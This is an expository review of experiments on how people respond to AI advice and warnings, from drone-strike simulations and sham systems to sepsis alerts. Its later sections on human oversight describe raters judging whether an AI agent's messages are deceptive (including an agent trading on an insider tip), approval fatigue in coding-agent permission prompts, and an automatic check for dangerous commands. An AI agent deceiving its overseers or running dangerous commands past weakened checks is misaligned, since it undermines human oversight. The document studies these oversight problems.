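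Beck and colleagues did not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful workers. They also told everyone that the figures came from an AI, so their experiment cannot show whether the sceptics would have been as suspicious of a human assistant. Attitudes also do not predict errors in every experiment. In the aircraft task, neither people's opinions of AI nor their background in it predicted how often they followed its wrong advice after the researchers accounted for the difference between cadets and the public.

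Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample suggests that reliance on AI may not rise or fall steadily with knowledge of it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little more were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A study of mostly beginners could therefore find that people discount AI advice, while a study of slightly better-informed people finds automation bias. The data are from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. By 2026, nearly half of the Greek teachers were using AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, so an "AI" label probably meant something different to them than it had to the public in 2022.

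## Experiments with warnings that carry no information

To find out how much of people's response to advice comes from the information in it, an experimenter can remove the information and keep everything else the same. Changing only the label on the advice shows how much its supposed source matters, but can't isolate the effect of the information because everyone receives the same information.

Suppose the company with the code-scanning system divides its engineers into three groups. One group gets no reports, another gets the system's real reports, and the third gets reports that name files picked at random. The random reports are placebo warnings, so they should not change an engineer's estimate of the chance of a flaw. If the engineers who get them rewrite sound code more often than those who get no reports, a report alone is enough to cause needless work. If the real reports lead to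 no better decisions than the random ones, the engineers gain nothing from the information in the real reports.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) distinguish placebo studies, which compare a sham system with no system, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a sham system with a working one. Medical researchers routinely use placebo controls to test whether a new pill works better than a patient's belief that they have taken one. Kosch and colleagues searched the literature on how people use computers and found 27 publications on placebo effects, only four of which had used a placebo control.

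Few experiments have used placebo risk warnings, but two described in earlier sections come close. Drivers who could see the road for themselves ignored beeps that were as common in safe clips as in hazardous ones. Physicians treating an invented disease were swayed by meaningless labels on their patients when they had little other information. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of random advice, sham systems, warnings on true news stories, and advisers with poor records.

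### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to make simulated life-or-death decisions. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

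Each participant did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a news item from Holbrook's university, the researchers first showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or as a projection. The second had 423 participants, all online.

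| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot gave its opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 63% over all the trials in the first experiment. UC Merced reports a fall to about 50%, but that figure covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed, which were half of the total.

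The robot introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's. Many participants still deferred to it. The statement may have reduced deference, but the researchers did not test a robot that left it out.

Participants would have found it difficult to tell that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues think they might have been expected to. Two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time will disagree in about 40% of cases, or roughly five times in 12. The robot disagreed about six times in 12. Without the correct answers, participants could hardly have distinguished it from a colleague as accurate as themselves.

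If the robot had been that good, each answer would have been about equally likely to be right when a participant and the robot disagreed, and anyone who thought the robot was better than that should have switched. Participants in the second experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average and themselves 2.85. Switching made sense given that belief, but they had little basis for the belief beyond the robot's own introduction.

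In the first experiment, participants tended to change answers they were less sure of. Those who kept their answer had been about 66% confident in it, compared with 49% for those who changed. Assuming their initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot later disagreed, they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment suggests that they abandoned correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. This conflicts with the paper's statistical analysis, so that experiment's accuracy figures may be unreliable.

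The direction of the advice also mattered. When the robot disagreed with them, participants were less likely to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The robot's random "enemy" answers, which were something like placebo warnings, therefore had less influence than its random all-clears. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The same difference may not appear in ordinary review work, where an engineer who acts on a false report loses only a few hours.

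Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. A reviewer who is reassured about a wrong answer has less reason to check it again.

The experiments did not include a robot that was usually right, so we can't tell whether people responded any less to random advice than they would have to good advice. The robot's appearance made little difference. A plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box changed people's answers 65.1% of the time when it disagreed, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid.

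### Systems that do not exist

People can also respond to an AI that does nothing. Kosch and colleagues told participants that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. There was no AI, and all the puzzles were equally difficult. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed they had AI support expected to do better than those without it, but they made about as many errors. In the second, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed AI. They thought they had done better with it, but again their error rates did not differ significantly.

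Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI. They attached electrodes to the fingers of 64 people and asked them to identify letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second. Some participants read that an AI would adapt the pace to their stress level and had improved performance in the past. Others read that the same AI was "unreliable" and "risky", and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. Everyone did the task once with the AI supposedly on and once with it off.

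Both groups expected to do better with the AI on. On average, they did somewhat better when they believed it was on, whichever description they had read. Using a mathematical model of response times and accuracy, Kloft and colleagues attributed the improvement to people taking in information faster. A second study, with 95 people online, confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

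Neither sham system issued warnings, so these experiments don't show how people would treat a false one. They do suggest that describing an AI negatively may do little to change what people expect from it. They also point to a problem with any trial that compares an alert system with no system. If staff concentrate harder because they think an AI is helping, their results may improve regardless of the alerts. Adding a placebo arm could separate the effect of this belief from the effect of the alerts.

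### False warnings on true news

Horne's experiment on false news tested only true warnings. Horne and Nevo (2025) then put warning labels on the wrong headlines in three experiments with 1,313 participants, reported in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*. Participants still relied on the labels when deciding what to trust.

A label on a true story is a planted error rather than a placebo, but a reader who can't check the story can't tell the two apart. If that reader has no evidence against the label, following it is a mistake but not automation bias.

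Horne and Nevo describe the behaviour as "ecologically rational", meaning that it suits the environment in which people learned it. Until now, humans have written most warning labels on news, and most of the labels have been right. Readers therefore learn to believe the labels, and they keep believing them when a less accurate system produces them.

If 95 of every 100 labels on a platform are correct, a reader who distrusts every labelled story will wrongly reject five true ones. If the platform then switches to an automated system with a precision of 60% and the labels look the same, the same reader will wrongly reject 40 true stories out of every 100 labelled. Horne and Nevo conclude that platforms should think carefully about what needs a label instead of trying to label every false story.

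In *Fake Claims of Fake News*, Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) studied true and false warnings that people received after reading a story. True warnings helped people discard misleading information, but only weakly. False warnings made people find accurate news less credible and remember it less well, even though they had already read it. Freeze and colleagues call this the tainted truth effect.

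Warnings can influence even people who distrust those who issue them, though less strongly. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a study in which warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 30% overall, and by 12.9% among people with no trust at all in fact-checkers. If labels on true headlines work the same way, even people who distrust fact-checkers will lose some confidence in accurate news.

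### Learning that an adviser is worthless

A reader who sees one false label has no reason to abandon a habit that usually works, but has good reason to once they know the same source has made several errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn in this way in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In the first two experiments they got about 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants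 changed their answer.

| Experiment | Confidence before the last conversation | Learned the correct answers? | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | By one that had been right half the time | By one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
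| 4 (AI advisers) | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

On questions with two options, an adviser that is right half the time carries no information, but one that is always wrong is as informative as a perfect adviser, because anyone who realises it is always wrong can choose the other option. The participants who still followed such an adviser after four straight errors were ignoring that information.

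Without feedback, the placebo adviser was almost as persuasive as the perfect one (88% compared with 90%). Feedback reduced its influence more when people were surer of their own answers. In the first experiment, where people were unsure about the last question, the placebo adviser persuaded 80% and the perfect one 95%. That difference was not statistically significant, although the perfect adviser shifted people's confidence significantly more. In the fourth experiment, where people were mostly confident, the placebo adviser persuaded 55% and the perfect one 90%.

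The third experiment was a harder test of the adviser's influence, because the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% gave in to an adviser with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback taught people to distrust the bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong.

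Participants who got no feedback had very little evidence of whether their adviser was accurate. Their first four conversations covered two questions they had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently got wrong. An adviser that was always right therefore agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, and so did one that was always wrong. Reviewers who know their field well would see a bad system contradict them more often than a good one. The participants could not use their own confidence to judge the adviser this way, because about 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

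People without feedback still judged the adviser's arguments to some extent. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they gave in to 81% of the true claims they had initially disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. But those who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical of the adviser in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

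People who are unsure seem barely able to tell true claims from false ones. In an analysis of all four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were only about one percentage point more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. This is a problem for warnings because reviewers are most likely to need help with cases they are least sure about.

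Some participants in the third experiment saw a single sentence from an "LLM Assistant" (a large language model, the technology behind chatbots) stating which answer was correct, instead of having a conversation with an adviser that argued its case. The single sentence is closer to an ordinary warning, such as a red light or a line in a report. It persuaded 17% of people in the last round, compared with 42% for the conversations. With feedback, the sentence persuaded 25% of people if the assistant had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 19% if the assistant had always been right and 16% if it had always been wrong.

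Statements without an explanation had less influence, but they also gave people nothing to evaluate. In the first four rounds without feedback, people accepted 25% of the true statements they had initially disagreed with and 32% of the false ones. An explanation can therefore make a false warning more persuasive, but it can also help a confident reviewer recognize that the warning is false.

Feedback did more to reduce trust in poor advisers than to increase trust in good ones. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the advisers had a track record, AI advisers persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. After four correct answers, they persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Human advisers persuaded 50% at the start and 51% after four correct answers. The humans wrote much shorter messages and often argued badly even for the right answer, so comparing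 them with the AI advisers does not isolate the effect of believing that an adviser is an AI.

People's opinions of the adviser did not always match what they did. In the first experiment, participants rated the reliability of the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% followed it on the last question. They also could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

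Some features of the experiments probably made people easier to persuade. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, and nobody earned anything extra for correct answers. The researchers had also told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, which most warning systems are not designed to be.

### When a good system fails

Reviewers at work are more likely to encounter a system that has become bad than one that always was. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI got steadily worse. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They all read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.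 The researchers chose the AI's recommendations themselves, and each block of ten recordings contained five normal and five abnormal ones.

| Block | AI accuracy | Abnormal recordings flagged (of 5) | Normal recordings flagged (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 5 |

In the third block, the AI flagged three normal recordings and three abnormal ones, so its warnings were no more informative than a coin toss. In the fourth, the AI was wrong about every recording, so a physician who noticed this could have classified them all correctly by reversing its answers.

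Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others had to record their own judgement first and could then revise it, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Their initial judgements also measured their accuracy without the AI, which stayed roughly level over the four blocks.

With the AI, average accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Following every recommendation would have lowered accuracy from 90% to zero, so participants' accuracy fell only about a quarter as much as the AI's. But from the second block onward they did worse than the unaided judgements, so even the placebo warnings in the third block reduced accuracy. In the first block, when the AI was informative, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. They followed too few good recommendations and too many bad ones.

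Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Physicians could have noticed that the AI was wrong from how often it disagreed with them. A physician who is right about three recordings in four would disagree with a 90% accurate AI about three times in ten, but with an AI that is always wrong about three times in four. The balanced design of the chatbot experiments removed this signal. But physicians had to trust their own judgement to use it, and their confidence fell as the disagreements increased. In the group that decided before seeing the AI's answer, even confidence in that first decision fell, although its accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the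 AI's reported 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Deciding first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The disagreements may have been more discouraging for participants who repeatedly saw the AI contradict an answer they had already written down. With 24 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

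In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch could have confused participants, but their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly in that block, so it probably doesn't explain the decline on its own. Everyone also did the blocks in the same order, and the AI failed much faster and more completely than most real systems would.

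Weaker evidence of the same insensitivity comes from office work. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, observed 15 people using a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden experimenter introduced flaws into some of its answers. After every step, software estimated each person's trust, mainly from whether they accepted the answer and partly from their ratings. The chatbot got worse 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the estimate did not change. This held equally for people with and without a background in the field.

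When estimated trust was too high, the screen also showed a notice asking the user to verify the output because the system could make mistakes. On its own, the notice left the estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 such steps. Ding and colleagues were testing their software, not the notice, so they had no comparison group that worked without the notice. They also relied on an observer to judge how serious each flaw was, and some participants may have seen a flaw and reasonably decided it didn't matter for the task.

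## People checking AI systems with the help of AI reports

The office workers in that experiment had to find the chatbot's flaws on their own, but people who check AI output increasingly have a second AI to help them. AI companies use human judgements to train and test models and to catch harmful actions by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. As the output grows longer and more complex, people struggle to check it unaided. A second AI can look up facts, suggest an answer or point out a possible fault.

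A false report from the assistant can do lasting damage, because if raters accept it and the company trains a model on their judgements, the training rewards the model for its mistakes. The assistant may also make the same mistakes as the model it helps to check. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI models overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. People are therefore most useful as checkers when they notice an AI's mistakes, but a misleading assistant can stop them from doing so.

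### Fewer corrections with help

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. For some items, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it as unsafe. For others, they judged whether an AI's message was deceptive or an agent's behaviour suspicious. The rest tested things like factual knowledge and reasoning. Three people judged each item without help, three others judged it with one kind of help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

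For the first kind of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in them so that raters would not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. For the second kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the other questions to the raters.

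| Share of items judged correctly | No help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Sonnet's suggestions barely changed raters' overall accuracy because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Raters got about 190 more items right among those Sonnet got right, but about 220 fewer among those it got wrong. For a company that already has Sonnet's answers, the lost corrections matter more than the gains, because it learns nothing from a person who agrees with a correct answer.

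Without help, raters approved about 10% of detailed unsafe plans. With help, they approved about 19% or 15%, depending on the kind of help. They also judged safe plans more accurately with help, so it may simply have made them more willing to approve any plan. Without help, people were better than Sonnet at spotting danger. On plans that spelled out the objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted.

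AI models also gave false warnings about other AIs. Some items were messages in which a trading agent explained a purchase it had made after an insider tip. Working alone, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest messages that unaided people judged correctly, while people wrongly flagged only two honest messages that Sonnet judged correctly. However, Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed.

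In one case, an agent told its manager that it had considered the tips when buying shares. Three unaided raters correctly judged the message honest. Three others saw Sonnet's suggestions, including one that the agent was trying to hide its real reason, and all three called the message deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have followed the false warning despite their doubts. Shi and colleagues picked this case because every assisted rater got it wrong, so although it illustrates how a false warning can mislead people, it doesn't show how often that happens.

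Raters often chose the answer Sonnet ranked first, even when the ranking was hidden. On the main set of deception questions, when that answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right about half the time, since these were yes-or-no questions. Sonnet may have given a more convincing reason for the wrong answer, or the questions it got wrong may have misled people too.

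The second kind of help often left raters with little to do except review a finished answer. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. In one example, raters had to choose between two replies to a user, and nearly every smaller answer favoured the same reply. All three raters with this help chose it, although all three unaided raters had correctly preferred the other. Working through the steps took them longer, but the steps mostly repeated Gemini's preference.

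Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions are observational and don't prove that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, making an average of about 175 judgements each, so a few unusually careful raters could account for some of the difference on unsafe plans. The researchers also used the model's answers when working alone to decide which items it got wrong, and those answers could differ from the report the raters saw. They chose tasks on which models often failed, so false reports were more common than they would be in easier work.

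A company could avoid the problem by having people judge without AI help, then deciding item by item whether to use their answer or the AI's. Someone who always chose correctly between unaided raters and Sonnet would be right on 78% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the methods that Shi and colleagues tried, which relied mainly on confidence, did slightly worse on average than always using the more accurate of the two. In 39 cases involving unsafe plans, people were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The method treated this consistency as high confidence and kept Sonnet's answer.

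### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The AI's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy in an earlier fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI that searched the web correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, more than human raters did. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided people.

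The researchers then tested what the AI should show people judging these difficult sentences. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence. All the assisted groups read warnings that the material could be misleading.

Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, whether or not they also saw the AI's confidence. Wrong verdicts shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled raters. Wrong verdicts shown alone did not make raters significantly less accurate, which fits the earlier finding that a chatbot's bare statement was less persuasive than a conversation.

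Only one version helped raters when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. It showed the search results and quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. Raters who saw it were correct 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong. Unaided raters were correct 61.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, so the difference in those cases could be due to chance. The AI's evidence may still be useful when its verdict is wrong, because an AI can quote the right passage and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

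Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters the AI's arguments for both verdicts. This neither helped nor harmed, and they suspect raters may have ignored the arguments.

When people judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3% if the people were shown evidence and 89.3% if they worked unaided. Some of that difference may have come from practice, because the unaided judgements came from an earlier round, when the raters had less of it. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. By then the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those who had no help.

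### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who have seen an AI's verdict can avoid its errors by looking for evidence themselves. In the larger of their two experiments, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated which answer was right, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, an older model. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

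After revising their estimate, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final estimate. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Still, after about 16 hours of research each, they got about 74% of their answers correct, which was no better than if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

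Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people who confirm those may take them as support for the conclusion. But the experiment does not prove that seeing the AI's answer was the cause, because anyone researching a question that misled GPT-4 might find more support online for the wrong answer. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer got 73% right, about the same as the 106 others. Two of the ten got nearly 90% right, more than any of the 106, but another two got less than 60%.

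Half of the 106 people also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the second wave of the experiment, people received a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but they too became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

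Arguments for both sides looked more promising in the other experiment, in which 192 people each questioned an older chatbot about four problems. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the other half on questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a reliable difference. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time.

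Recchia and colleagues think an earlier, more optimistic result may have depended on what people already knew. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people talking to a chatbot did better on difficult questions than the chatbot alone or unaided people. On the factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for longer were less likely to be right. This would be expected if people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's, but they may simply have asked more about harder questions. Still, if knowing the answer was people's main advantage, that advantage will shrink as models learn more.

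The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), adds that its results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debates between AIs over several rounds.

### Where checks on a coding agent fail

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed people's checking step by step to see where it failed, which counting wrong answers does not show. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks using a coding agent that wrote the code. On two tasks the code was correct, on two it visibly failed a set of automatic tests, and on two it passed the tests but contained a planted error. In the last two tasks, the passed tests were in effect a false all-clear, though participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

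In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero, as it should have been. The table shows what happened in the 71 tasks with a hidden error for which the researchers had a result.

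| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

Participants left 43 errors in place, and in 29 of these cases they never tested anything specific to the task. General checks included rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code, which amounts to asking for another report from the same source. Participants recognised the error in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence of it in front of them, but they had more trouble working out what might be wrong in the first place.

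In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. More experienced programmers fixed more errors, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

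After three tasks, participants learned how their code had done in fuller testing. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% after it. More of their checks were specific to the task after the feedback, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since every participant received feedback.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden error came right after a task that had failed its tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. The share of errors fixed also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a different set of planted errors could have produced quite different totals.

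### Permission prompts

Coding agents also ask people to check individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. For the user, these prompts work much like alarms that are nearly always needless, though they are not quite risk warnings because they do not state that the action is dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, gave an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention.

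Like the high override rate for drug alerts in Seoul, this approval rate may be sensible. Suppose one command in 5,000 is dangerous and reading each command carefully takes ten seconds. Finding one dangerous command then takes about 14 hours. That is worthwhile if the command would destroy a company's data, but not if the user could easily undo it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some requests closely, though they may reject a plan because they want something else.

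To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, although tiredness could also explain the decline.

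The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check that decides which actions to block. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but the comparison included no safe commands, so it does not show how often the check would block those.

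Many users were already avoiding the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Such users get no protection from the prompts, even against the rare command they would have refused.

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. They had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. If they had reviewed everything the check allowed and behaved the same way, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

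## Field trials and records of risk alerts in hospitals, courts and child protection

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had nothing of their own at risk, and each encountered a dangerous command within a single session. Hospital staff, judges and child-protection workers, by contrast, receive risk warnings for years, usually about rare problems, and a wrong decision can kill someone or break up a family. Trials and records from these workplaces show behaviour that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

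Field trials and records are also harder to interpret, because researchers often can't establish which warnings were true. Suppose a hospital system warns about 100 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. If staff treat all 100 and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 20, the records will show that ten patients deteriorated and 90 did not. The system's precision will appear to be 10% instead of 20%, because treatment made ten true warnings look false. When the authorities remove a child who may be at risk, researchers can't observe whether the child would have been harmed at home.

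### Sepsis and drug alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested one such model, made by the records company Epic Systems, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis. It therefore flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity), and about 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its precision).

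Even the true alerts added little, because in 660 of the 843 cases the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have sped up treatment in the other 183. A doctor would have had to examine about 38 patients with alerts to find one such patient.

Whether ignoring such alerts is a mistake depends on what staff would have to do in response. If each alert calls for ten minutes at the bedside, finding one of the 183 patients takes a little over six hours, which many hospitals would accept. By the threshold explained earlier, giving antibiotics straight away is worthwhile only if treating sepsis late is at least 37 times as bad as giving a needless course of antibiotics.

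*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to both workload and the model's errors. It also reports that one measure of the model's success fell from 87% to 63% when the evaluation used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, so many of its alerts added nothing to what they already believed.

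Epic had reported much better results. One of the Michigan researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Epic and the researchers therefore disagreed about which warnings were true and how good the model was.

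Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the alert threshold for each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | False-alarm rate | Precision over the whole stay | High scores per one followed by sepsis within four hours |
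|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 43 |

The false-alarm rate in Oregon was three times the rate at MetroHealth, but precision was higher in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The precision figures count a patient's first alert as true if sepsis followed at any point in the stay. The last column uses a stricter standard and counts a high score as true only if the patient was about to become seriously ill, which is what a nurse who sees the score wants to know. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and at least 23 of every 24 high scores were false by this standard.

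At the same sensitivity, the first version had a precision of only 7% to 14% in these health systems. The comparison may slightly favour the second version, because staff saw alerts only from that one. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if there was organ damage and staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert might lead a doctor to do both, so some alerts may count as true only because a doctor acted on them. But sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived, which suggests that any such effect was not large.

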